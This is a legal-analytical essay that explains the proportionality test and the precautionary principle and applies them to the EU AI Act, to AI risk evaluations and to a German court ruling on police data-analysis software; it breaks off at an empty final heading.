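# The proportionality principle in AI regulation and in precautions about sentience

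## How to run a proportionality test, and where its steps come from

Proportionality is a principle of public law for judging measures that restrict people's rights or put burdens on them. A court, or an official checking a measure in advance, asks four questions in a fixed order. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim? Does it help to achieve that aim (suitability)? Would something less restrictive achieve the aim equally well (necessity)? Is the gain worth the harm (balancing, also called proportionality in the strict sense)? A measure that fails any one of these steps fails the whole test. German courts developed the test, the courts of the European Union adopted it, and judges in Canada, Israel, South Africa and elsewhere use versions of it. The word "proportionality" has separate meanings in criminal sentencing and in the law of war.

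A small Canadian drug case, R v Oakes, is a good worked example. In December 1981 police in London, Ontario, arrested David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of cannabis resin and $619.45 in cash. He told them the drug was for his own use and the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, a court that found him in possession had to presume he meant to traffic unless he proved otherwise, and trafficking carried a sentence of up to life in prison. The Supreme Court agreed with Oakes that this reversal of the burden of proof infringed his right to be presumed innocent. But section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits "reasonable limits" on rights if the state can justify them, and Chief Justice Brian Dickson used the case to set out how a government must justify such limits.

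### The four steps

The court begins with the aim. In Canada it must be "pressing and substantial", and the government has to prove this, like everything else in the test, on the balance of probabilities. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law as it stood in December 2024, the aim must be the one Parliament had when it passed the law, not one the government devised later to defend it. Saving money is rarely enough by itself. The evidence comes mostly from documents such as the text of the law, parliamentary debates and committee reports. Few measures fail at this step, and in Oakes nobody doubted the importance of protecting the public from drug trafficking. The wording of the aim still matters a good deal, because if a government could define its aim as doing exactly what the law does, no alternative could achieve it equally well, and the law would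 automatically pass the necessity step.

To test suitability, which Canadian judges call rational connection, a court checks whether the measure can further its aim. The government should bring scientific evidence of this causal link where it is available. Where nobody can measure the link, as with the effect of hate speech on discrimination, reason and logic may be enough. The government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further its aim. German judges are about as lenient. Arai-Takahashi, in *Proportionality* (1999), found that very few measures had ever failed this step in Germany, among them a ban on agencies that arranged shared car journeys. German courts also judge a measure as of the time it was decided on, so a law based on a reasonable forecast does not become unsuitable if the forecast later proves wrong, although the legislature may then have to amend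 it.

Yet the law in Oakes, the founding Canadian example, failed the suitability step. Dickson held that nobody could rationally infer an intent to traffic from possession of a very small quantity of a drug. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes* records that the Court declared section 8 "of no force or effect" on 28 February 1986. Mathen (2012), in *Rational Connections*, reads the reasoning as a kind of overbreadth, in which a law that will predictably convict people who lack the guilty intent is irrational on its own terms. This is a demanding and slightly odd idea of rationality, because the presumption surely did help the state to convict traffickers. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg thought that the case belonged at the necessity step, and the Court has since moved towards his view. In R v Laba (1994) it held that a presumption need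 only be a logical method of pursuing the legislative goal, and it left the gap between the proved fact and the presumed fact to a later stage of the test. The law in Oakes would therefore probably pass the suitability step today.

At the necessity step, the judge looks for another measure that would restrict the right less and still achieve the aim. In Oakes, an obvious alternative was for Parliament to require the accused only to point to some evidence of personal use, after which the prosecution would have had to prove intent in the ordinary way. Governments should present evidence of which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and judges may look at how other countries handle the same problem. A measure fails if the judge can name a less restrictive alternative and the government cannot explain what is wrong with it.

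The outcome depends heavily on how well the alternative has to work. The classic German test requires it to be "equally effective", which favours governments because almost any gentler measure is a little less effective. In economic cases, the German constitutional court has required the alternative's effectiveness to be clear in every respect, which Arai-Takahashi observes may amount to putting the burden of proof on the person complaining. Canada was at first stricter with governments. Oakes required a law to impair the right "as little as possible", but within ten months, in R v Edwards Books, a case about Sunday shop closing, Dickson required only that the law impair it as little as is "reasonably possible".

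Choudhry (2006), in *So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?*, traces the trouble to a conflict that Oakes created. The judgment demanded definitive proof at every step, but governments have to legislate on incomplete facts. Either the person whose right the law limits or the people it is supposed to protect must bear the risk that the government is wrong about the facts, and Choudhry criticizes the Court for never deciding consistently which. The present Canadian rule is a compromise in which an alternative counts if it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to exactly the same degree.

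Balancing is the last step, and the only one at which the judge weighs the severity of the harm in its own right. The earlier steps assess the measure in relation to its aim, so a perfectly tailored law can pass them and still do too much harm. The judge needs evidence of the law's actual effects, good and bad, which may mean monitoring it after it comes into force. Failure at this step alone is very rare in Canada. Department of Justice Canada lists a single Supreme Court example, R v K.R.J. (2016). Parliament had applied a new ban on contact with children to people who had offended before the ban existed. The aim was pressing, the ban served that aim, and no gentler version would have worked as well, but the Court found the extra protection too speculative to justify punishing people under a rule they could not have known about.

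### From the Berlin police to the Court of Justice

The test grew out of police law. Prussia's General Land Law of 1794 charged the police with preserving public peace, safety and order and with averting danger, and officials read "order" so widely that it covered nearly all of life. In 1879 the Berlin police used this power to issue an ordinance against buildings that would spoil the view of the national monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. They refused a landowner permission to build a four-storey apartment house. On 14 June 1882 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the landowner.

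The court did not weigh anything in the Kreuzberg judgment, although histories of proportionality usually start with it. Durner explains in *Kreuzbergerkenntnis* that the court held the ordinance invalid because it had no basis in statute. The police had power to avert dangers, not to promote the general welfare, and a somewhat less open view is not a danger. Under the modern test, the ordinance would fail at or before the first step. The necessity step came in the court's later cases, when judges began to examine whether the police had gone further than their objective required. German lawyers still repeat the jurist Fritz Fleiner's phrase for this idea, that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

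After the Second World War, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, or BVerfG) extended proportionality from the police to parliaments. Its *Apotheken-decision* (1958) struck down a Bavarian law that let a qualified pharmacist open a new pharmacy only if the public needed one and neighbouring pharmacies would not suffer too much. The court graded restrictions on occupational freedom by severity. Rules on how people practise a trade need only sensible reasons of the common good. Conditions that a candidate can meet by effort, such as training, must protect a particularly important public interest and be proportionate to it. Conditions outside the candidate's control, such as a cap on numbers, are generally acceptable only against serious dangers that are "provable or highly probable". A legislature may move to a stricter level only if it can show, with high probability,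 that measures at the level below would not work. The judges also suspected that such caps serve to protect established businesses from competition, which they refused to accept as a justification.

The European Court of Justice began to adopt proportionality in 1970, in a dispute about maize. Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, a Frankfurt trading company, held a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of 1967 and had to lodge a deposit of half a unit of account per tonne to guarantee that it would. It exported only part of the amount, lost part of the deposit and argued that the system was disproportionate. The Court considered the alternatives and upheld the deposit system. It reasoned that merely requiring traders to report unused licences would not give officials reliable forecasts of trade, and that fines after the event would be slow and hard to collect from traders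 abroad.

A sugar trader successfully challenged a penalty in *The Queen, Ex Parte E. D. and F. Man (Sugar) Ltd* (1985). The company had applied for an export licence a few hours late, and the authorities had kept its whole deposit of about £1.67 million. The Court held that EU law cannot penalise someone as severely for breaching a secondary, administrative duty as for breaching the main duty, which here was to export the sugar.

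### Two provisions, and how hard judges look

EU law now contains the principle in two places. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary to ...". This applies even when no fundamental right is involved, so a member state can invoke it against a regulation that is merely more burdensome than necessary. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to restrictions of rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, and no benefit, however large, can justify destroying that essence. A statute such as the EU AI Act has to satisfy both provisions, and satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying the other.

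Courts review some measures much more closely than others. In Fedesa (1990), drug makers and farmers challenged an EU ban on certain hormones for fattening livestock, arguing that science had not shown the hormones to be dangerous. The Court of Justice replied that in a field where the legislature makes political choices, it would annul a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. Judges apply the same restraint, often called review for manifest error, to most complex economic and technical legislation. One reason is that a legislature can commission studies, hear the affected groups and negotiate compromises between them, while a court sees only one dispute and the evidence that the two sides chose to bring. The other is that when experts disagree about what will happen, an unelected judge who overrules the legislature is only replacing one forecast with another.

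Even under this restrained review, the legislature must show that it considered the basic facts. In 2006 the Court annulled a reform of EU cotton subsidies because the Council could not show that it had taken such facts into account, including the growers' labour costs. The Court also defers less when a measure interferes more with rights. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014) it strictly reviewed and struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about practically everyone's communications for between six months and two years. Canadian judges similarly defer when a law mediates between competing social groups, but much less when the state is prosecuting an individual, which helps to explain why they upheld the Sunday closing law and struck down the presumption against Oakes.

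### Can anyone weigh a right?

All this leaves open how a judge should do the balancing. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in the postscript to the English edition of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (2002), proposed a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The upper line describes the right and the lower line the competing aim. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how much the aim would lose without the measure. Each is scored 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). A is the abstract weight of the right or aim, apart from the case at hand. R is the reliability of the evidence, scored 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. The right prevails if W is above 1, and the measure stands if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the legislature may choose.

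Suppose the abstract weights are equal and so cancel. A measure interferes seriously with a right (4), and the evidence of this is reliable (1). The measure's gain is moderate (2), and the evidence for it is only plausible (1/2). Then W = (4 × 1) / (2 × 1/2) = 4/1 = 4, and the right prevails by a wide margin.

Alexy's favourite illustration is a real case in which a court ordered a satirical magazine, *Titanic*, to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer. The magazine had called him a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". Alexy counts the award as a serious interference with free expression. He rates the harm done by "born murderer" as moderate at most, which gives 4/2 = 2, so the magazine wins on that phrase. He rates the harm done by "cripple" as serious, which gives 4/4 = 1, so the damages for that word could stand. The Federal Constitutional Court had reached the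 same two results without using numbers.

The formula helps separate questions that lawyers tend to mix up, above all how bad a harm is and how strong the evidence for it is. But its numbers shouldn't be trusted beyond that, because the result can depend on how the grades are numbered. On Alexy's scale, a serious interference on plausible evidence against a moderate gain on reliable evidence comes to 2 against 2, a stalemate. If light, moderate and serious were numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the same case would come to 1.5 against 2, and the measure would win. Alexy doubles the number at each grade because he thinks each further step of interference with a right should be harder to justify than the last. This is a moral view about rights, and somebody has to argue for it before the calculation starts.

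Critics raise two deeper objections to balancing. First, Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that balancing presupposes a common scale for values that have none, and that talk of weights hides moral reasoning that judges should do openly. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court had once compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Second, critics argue that balancing turns a right into one interest among others, which a large enough benefit to enough people will outweigh. Grégoire Webber pressed this point in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009). He holds that a right, once properly specified, settles what the state may do to a person, and that specifying it is largely the legislature's job.

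Defenders answer the first half by separating measurement from comparison. Virgílio Afonso da Silva pointed out in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011) that, even without a common unit, people can see that a trivial gain in one value does not justify a grave loss in another. Kai Möller replied in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) that "balancing" often just means moral reasoning about which consideration should take priority, so Tsakyrakis was attacking one crude version of it.

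These replies seem good enough for lopsided cases, which may be most of the cases a court ought to decide against a legislature. They help much less when both sides have weighty claims, though Alexy's own stalemate rule leaves those decisions to the legislature anyway. The critics have the stronger case on the demotion of rights. A defender can give rights a high abstract weight, or exempt their essence from balancing as Article 52(1) does, but a sufficiently good reason can still defeat a right outside that essence. Proportionality lawyers mostly accept this, and think that requiring a reason, with evidence, protects rights enough.

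### When the danger is uncertain too

The BVerfG's demand for "provable or highly probable" dangers would stop a government from acting early against a harm that science does not yet understand. The legal answer is the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures before anyone has scientifically established a serious risk. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states it for the environment, the EU treaties include it in environmental policy, and the EU courts have extended it to health. In 1998, the Court of Justice upheld the ban on exporting British beef during the BSE crisis, ruling that the institutions need not wait to act until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent.

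Taken alone, the principle has no brake. Nearly any activity might do serious harm, and so might many of the precautions against it. In February 2000 the European Commission published a communication that supplied the brake by making precautions themselves subject to proportionality. Before acting, authorities should identify the potentially harmful effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can, including how uncertain it is. How much risk is acceptable the Commission treated as a political decision. The measure must then be in proportion to the level of protection chosen, and it should not aim at zero risk, which is seldom attainable. A total ban may sometimes be the only possible response, but the authorities should first consider whether tighter controls, lower exposure or provisional limits would give equivalent protection. The measure should also treat like cases alike and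 be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas. The authorities have to examine the costs and benefits both of acting and of doing nothing, and not only the economic ones. (Jonathan Birch's PARC tests, for precautions on behalf of beings that may be sentient, have a similar structure.)

Alexy's numbers, which the Commission did not use, roughly show how the two principles fit together. A serious harm (4) supported by merely plausible evidence (1/2) counts for 2. A burden that is certain counts for 1 if it is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. The harm therefore outweighs a light burden, equals a moderate one and is outweighed by a serious one. This means that weak evidence can justify light precautions fairly easily, but can hardly justify drastic ones until it improves.

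For that reason the Commission treated precautionary measures as provisional. Authorities should keep them only while the science remains incomplete and the risk too high for society to accept, and should review them as new findings come in. They may also decide who has to produce those findings. Where the law already requires approval before sale, as for medicines and pesticides, the manufacturer must show that the product is safe. Elsewhere the Commission left the choice of whether the producer or the public authority must do the research to be made case by case.

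## Judging the bans and duties in the EU AI Act

Courts usually apply the proportionality test to a single measure after someone challenges it. EU lawmakers drafting the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, had to assess whole classes of software in advance, including software that did not exist yet. In recital 26, part of the preamble that explains the rules, they promised to match the type of rule and its requirements to how serious and widespread the risks are. They did this by sorting AI systems into four tiers.

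The Act's top tier consists of banned practices. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build face recognition databases. The second tier covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams, rates people's credit or helps control a surgical robot. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, will have to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and check that the system conforms to the rules before selling it. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, carries almost no new duties.

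### Balancing by category

The lawmakers weighed benefits against harms in advance when they set each tier. They banned practices whose harm they decided no benefit would justify, and classed uses as high-risk where they decided the benefits could justify the risk once the provider had taken certain precautions. The people who apply the Act therefore mostly classify systems instead of repeating that weighing. For example, an employer may not use software to read emotions from the faces or voices of staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Showing that the software has made the staff happier does not lift the ban. A call centre may use the same software on its customers, but the system is high-risk and must meet the duties.

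The high-risk list provides certainty. A company planning a CV-sorting product knows before it writes any code that the duties will apply, and a rejected applicant does not have to prove that this particular product is dangerous. But the list fits the actual risks less well. The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that it covers tools that only find duplicate records or improve the wording of a text, if somebody uses them in a listed field, while the Act leaves out military AI entirely.

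Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a system in a listed field by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The provider has to justify the exemption, record its reasoning and register the system. In 2026 lawmakers shortened the registration form, explicitly to make it more proportionate, but kept the duty to register.

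### The ban on "nudification" tools

The EU added to its bans in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, three days after the Official Journal published it.

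Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, so they have to pass the proportionality test.

Nobody would dispute the aim of protecting the dignity and private life of the people depicted, mostly women, and the rights of children. The bans also pass the suitability test fairly easily, because they need only help achieve that aim. They will not remove software people have already downloaded, and the Act's rules on use do not cover people acting in a purely private capacity, whom the criminal law has to deal with. But many people would never make such images without an app that does it for them, and the lawmakers were worried above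 all about abuse at scale.

At the necessity step, a judge would look for a less restrictive measure. The EU could have left the tools on sale and punished only those who misuse them, but police would then have to trace each offender after the images had spread. Compulsory labels would do little, since a picture can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake. Banning only the apps built for this purpose would miss general image generators that produce the same pictures on request. The lawmakers therefore covered both. They banned purpose-built apps outright. A general image generator falls under the ban only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse.

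The balancing is not difficult either, because the exceptions preserve most of what is valuable. The ban on intimate images does not cover pictures made with consent, cartoons, medical imaging, or edits, such as a new background, that expose no more of the body.

European Union lawmakers make part of this case in recital 14, where they call the bans "closely tailored" and list their limits. They discuss no alternatives, which is a weak defence of necessity even for a ban that probably passes that test. They also leave some of the weighing to companies. A company that releases an open image model, which anyone may copy and alter, must judge which safeguards are reasonable for it, and a regulator may later disagree.

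### How much evidence does a category need?

The nudification ban addresses a harm that was already widespread. Much of the Act rests on thinner evidence, which is central to Ebers's argument that important parts of it are not truly risk-based. When it proposed the Act, the Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions and pre-suggested answers. Parliament and the Council then added further categories with little or no explanation.

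Ebers also objects that the lawmakers counted the harms of AI systems and mostly ignored the benefits. In his example, a medical device that uses an opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than one that uses a simpler program whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Under EU medical device law, the manufacturer may argue that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk from opacity. The AI Act applies to the same device, but it is unclear whether the Act allows the same argument. Ebers also argues, less convincingly, that violations of fundamental rights don't come in degrees and so don't belong in a system of risk levels. Courts assess how serious an interference with a right is whenever they apply a proportionality test, and only then decide whether the interference was lawful.

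One argument for broad, precautionary categories is that evidence of harm is hard to get without regulation. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software ranked her low, let alone why, and the company that sold the software has little reason to publish any pattern in its rankings. The Act's duties include keeping the logs and filing the incident reports that would supply this evidence. If lawmakers had to wait for proof, they might wait indefinitely, and the precautionary principle allows them to act first. EU judges would in any case review most of these choices only for manifest error.

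This is a good argument for the high-risk duties, which burden a business without closing it. It is weaker for bans, because lawmakers would be imposing their heaviest burden on merely plausible evidence. But some bans depend less on prediction. Many people think social scoring is wrong in itself, whatever the accident statistics show.

Precaution also requires the authorities to review their measures. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the banned practices and the high-risk list, and when it adds a use to the list it must take the likely benefits into account. Ebers wants it to weigh benefits as a separate criterion instead of as one factor among many, which seems a modest request. But the Commission will have little evidence for these reviews until the duties start producing records, and the EU has now postponed the duties.

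### Should the duties wait for the standards?

The high-risk duties were due to apply to systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment, credit and education, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The amendment delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

The main reason was a shortage of harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure it. The law presumes that a provider who follows a standard complies with the requirement it covers. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards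 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

A duty can be useful even without a standard. A company that checks its hiring software for bias with its own method still gives applicants some protection. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary, since providers can show compliance in other ways. She thinks the more substantial cause of the problem is that member states were also late in setting up the national enforcement authorities, without which the Act cannot work. The lawmakers' best argument for waiting is therefore that it would provide similar protection for less money, because a provider who invents its own methods now may have to replace them when the standards arrive.

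But the delay also takes protection away from people, at least for a time, and should face the same test. A job applicant would have trouble bringing such a challenge in court, but a lawmaker can still apply the test. The delay is weakest on necessity, because the amendment postpones more than its reason justifies. Under the Act, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and organisations must tell people when a system in a listed field helps to make decisions about them. Neither duty requires a technical standard, but both are in the same part of the Act as the technical duties, and lawmakers postponed the whole part. They also postponed the fundamental rights impact assessment, which doesn't require a technical standard either.

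The Commission originally proposed a more closely tailored delay, in which the duties would start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the present dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around those, but the duties will start on them whether the standards are ready early or late.

The delay may also leave people unprotected for longer than sixteen months. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that begins selling a CV-sorting system in November 2027 could keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but every month of delay allows more systems to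 qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How many private systems stay exempt will depend on what regulators count as a significant change, since most software companies update their products constantly.

Data protection and anti-discrimination law still give job applicants some protection in the meantime. But the lawmakers justify the new dates in recital 40 by the costs of implementation. They give no estimate of the harm that the duties would have prevented, despite the Commission's guidance on precaution. Based on what they have offered, the delay looks easy to defend for the technical duties but hard to defend for the duties to inform people.

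Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, doubts that the amendment will even help companies much. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that it mostly provided more time, while the real faults lie in the Act's design. The same standards are supposed to serve healthcare, policing and education, and one that works in a hospital may mean little in a school. There are few independent bodies to assess the products that need it. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may be just as unsure in 2027. She praises the nudification ban because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

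"Mostly" is about right, but the amendment did make some changes of substance. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used solely for convenience or to optimise performance, and whose failure would endanger nobody, no longer makes a product high-risk. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into its own safety law, which deals with one of the overlaps Ebers had complained about. These changes make the categories fit better, and they may matter more in the long run than the dates. They have not made the reform popular. Stan (2026) reported that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow and digital-rights groups think it goes too far, in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

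### A threshold of computing power

Sorting by use does not work for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, because the same model can write poems or look for flaws in banking software. The lawmakers instead used the amount of computation that went into training. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The 2026 amendment did not change this figure.

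A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

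The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider may rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark performance and number of users, and the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

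Ebers objects that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since a smaller model can be just as dangerous, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups below the threshold. Raposo adds that only a few developers can tell with confidence whether they have crossed it. Her objection seems weaker, because those few are largely the developers the rule is meant for. Ebers is right that the threshold is a crude measure, and it will become cruder as developers learn to do more with less computation.

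The compute threshold is still defensible as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but not the model's abilities, and the Act allows for correction when a model is wrongly included or left out. The presumption in Oakes was also rebuttable, but it rested on very weak evidence. A very large training run is much better evidence of what a model can do, and the presumption leads to a set of duties instead of a prison sentence. The Commission may also change the threshold or add other indicators without new legislation.

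### When may a regulator demand a test?

The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) applied suitability, necessity and balancing to this question in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, after a series of workshops organised by the Commission's AI Office. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

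They measure an evaluation's effectiveness by how much it reveals about a particular risk. To be suitable, it must reveal a certain minimum. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, relate to the risk in question and follow sound measurement practice. A test that all models pass or all models fail doesn't detect differences between them. How far an evaluation must satisfy each criterion depends on the case.

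At the necessity step, a regulator compares evaluations. An evaluation fails if another provides at least as much information with a lower burden. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the test, and its intrusiveness, such as whether outsiders need access to sensitive parts of the model. In the following invented figures, information is scored out of 100, burden is money only, and an evaluation needs a score of at least 40 to be suitable.

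| Evaluation | Information | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | €5,000 | Unsuitable, below the minimum |
| B | 50 | €20,000 | Passes necessity |
| C | 45 | €60,000 | Fails necessity: B costs less and reveals more |
| D | 80 | €150,000 | Passes necessity |
| E | 82 | €600,000 | Depends on whether two points are a real difference |

There is no good reason to require evaluation C while B exists. E is harder to judge. If the gap between the scores of 82 and 80 is within the error of measurement, or too small to matter for this risk, D is equally effective and E fails the necessity test. Otherwise, E passes even though it costs four times as much, and it can be rejected only at the balancing stage. In practice, no single score exists, because one test may reveal more about one part of a risk and less about another. Mougan and colleagues therefore call for several measures of information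 and accept that somebody will have to judge which differences matter.

They illustrate this with three real evaluations of whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the relevant sections of code, where researchers have inserted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run, but much easier than a real attack, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous in this way, but success doesn't show that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, which helps evaluators see where a model gets stuck, but they have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results more statistically robust, but it appears to be the most expensive.

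All three tests pass the necessity step, because each has a version that provides a level of information neither of the others can provide at a lower cost. This comparison relies on descriptions of the tests, without measured scores or costs, but other comparisons would often have the same result. Necessity, used this way, rules out only plainly wasteful tests. A regulator can't use it to choose between the cheap test and the thorough one, and so has to decide by balancing, the step at which judges have the least guidance.

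For that step, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap, simple test and moving to more demanding ones as needed. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if the model does well, the result is unclear or other signs point to a higher risk. They apply the precautionary principle by giving considerable weight to continuing until the evaluators are confident in their estimate. A model may do badly on a simple test because the evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions, so Mougan and colleagues would stop early only after a clear and convincing failure. Starting with the cheap test may save very little for the most capable models, which will probably pass it anyway.

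The burden also depends on the company's resources. A cost of €600,000 could ruin a small firm, but a developer above the threshold has typically spent millions on training. Such a developer may find a delayed release or outside access to the model's inner workings more burdensome than the cost.

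## Judging a particular use by police, welfare agencies or armed forces

When a court reviews state surveillance, the outcome usually depends on the balancing step. In a judgment of 16 February 2023 on software that analyses police databases, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court structured that step more than courts usually do.

### The German data analysis case

Hesse in 2018 and Hamburg in 2019 passed nearly identical laws that let police link separate databases and analyse them together. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, which runs on Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir. Hamburg's police never used the power. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation in Berlin, and several partners brought constitutional complaints against the laws. Complainants often have to go through the lower courts first.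 In the interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains that they can challenge a law directly if it permits secret measures, because the people affected may never find out.

The laws restricted the right to informational self-determination, which is roughly a person's right to decide how others use data about her. They passed the first three steps fairly easily. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's official summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim and the software could help achieve it. The laws were also necessary, because no gentler method would produce the same intelligence as effectively. A law that opened only some of the files to analysis would have been gentler, but the police would probably have found less. A Canadian court, which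 accepts somewhat less effective alternatives, might have ruled that the laws failed at this third step.

At the balancing step, the German judges counted two harms. One arises when police reuse data for a new purpose. The usual check is whether police could lawfully collect the same data today for that purpose. Both laws let police combine data from almost any source, so the laws would have needed clear rules for applying this check.

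The other harm comes from what the analysis reveals. Records that disclose little separately can add up to something close to a full profile of a person. The software may also turn innocent people into suspects. The GFF gives the example of someone who is in a police file only because she witnessed an accident.

The severity of this second harm depends on how the legislature designs the power. It rises with the amount of data, especially data about bystanders. It also rises if the methods are error-prone or likely to discriminate, or if officers cannot retrace how the software made a connection. The court then matched the severity to the conditions for using the power:

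| What the law permits | What must be at stake | What must trigger the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A serious interference, such as unlimited data and open-ended methods | Life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty | An identifiable danger |
| A less severe interference | At least a considerable interest, such as preventing considerable crimes | An identifiable danger |
| A less severe interference | A particularly weighty interest | Possibly something less than an identifiable danger |
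| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or that only locates dangerous places without producing personal information | No special interest | Possibly nothing beyond the ordinary limits on reusing data |

An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) exists when specific facts point to a foreseeable harm and to particular people who will be involved. The harm need not be imminent, but a general expectation that burglars will strike again is not enough.

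The Hesse and Hamburg laws belonged in the top row because they limited neither the data nor the methods. Their wording covered self-learning systems, open searches for statistical anomalies and even predictions of how dangerous a person might be. The laws failed because they let the police run such analyses without an identifiable danger. The police only had to consider the analysis necessary, in the individual case, to prevent an offence on a list that included mere preparatory acts.

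Hesse's police described a narrower practice, in which they always started from a crime that somebody had committed or was suspected of committing, and then asked whether similar crimes were likely. The technology for unlimited analysis also didn't exist yet. The court still ruled against the law, because it judged what the law permitted rather than how the police used it. The wording of the law matters because it provides most of the protection for people who never learn of a search and so can't complain about it afterwards.

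The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse keep using its platform until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on strict conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and could not include data from the most intrusive sources, such as phone tapping and undercover investigators.

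### What lawmakers did next

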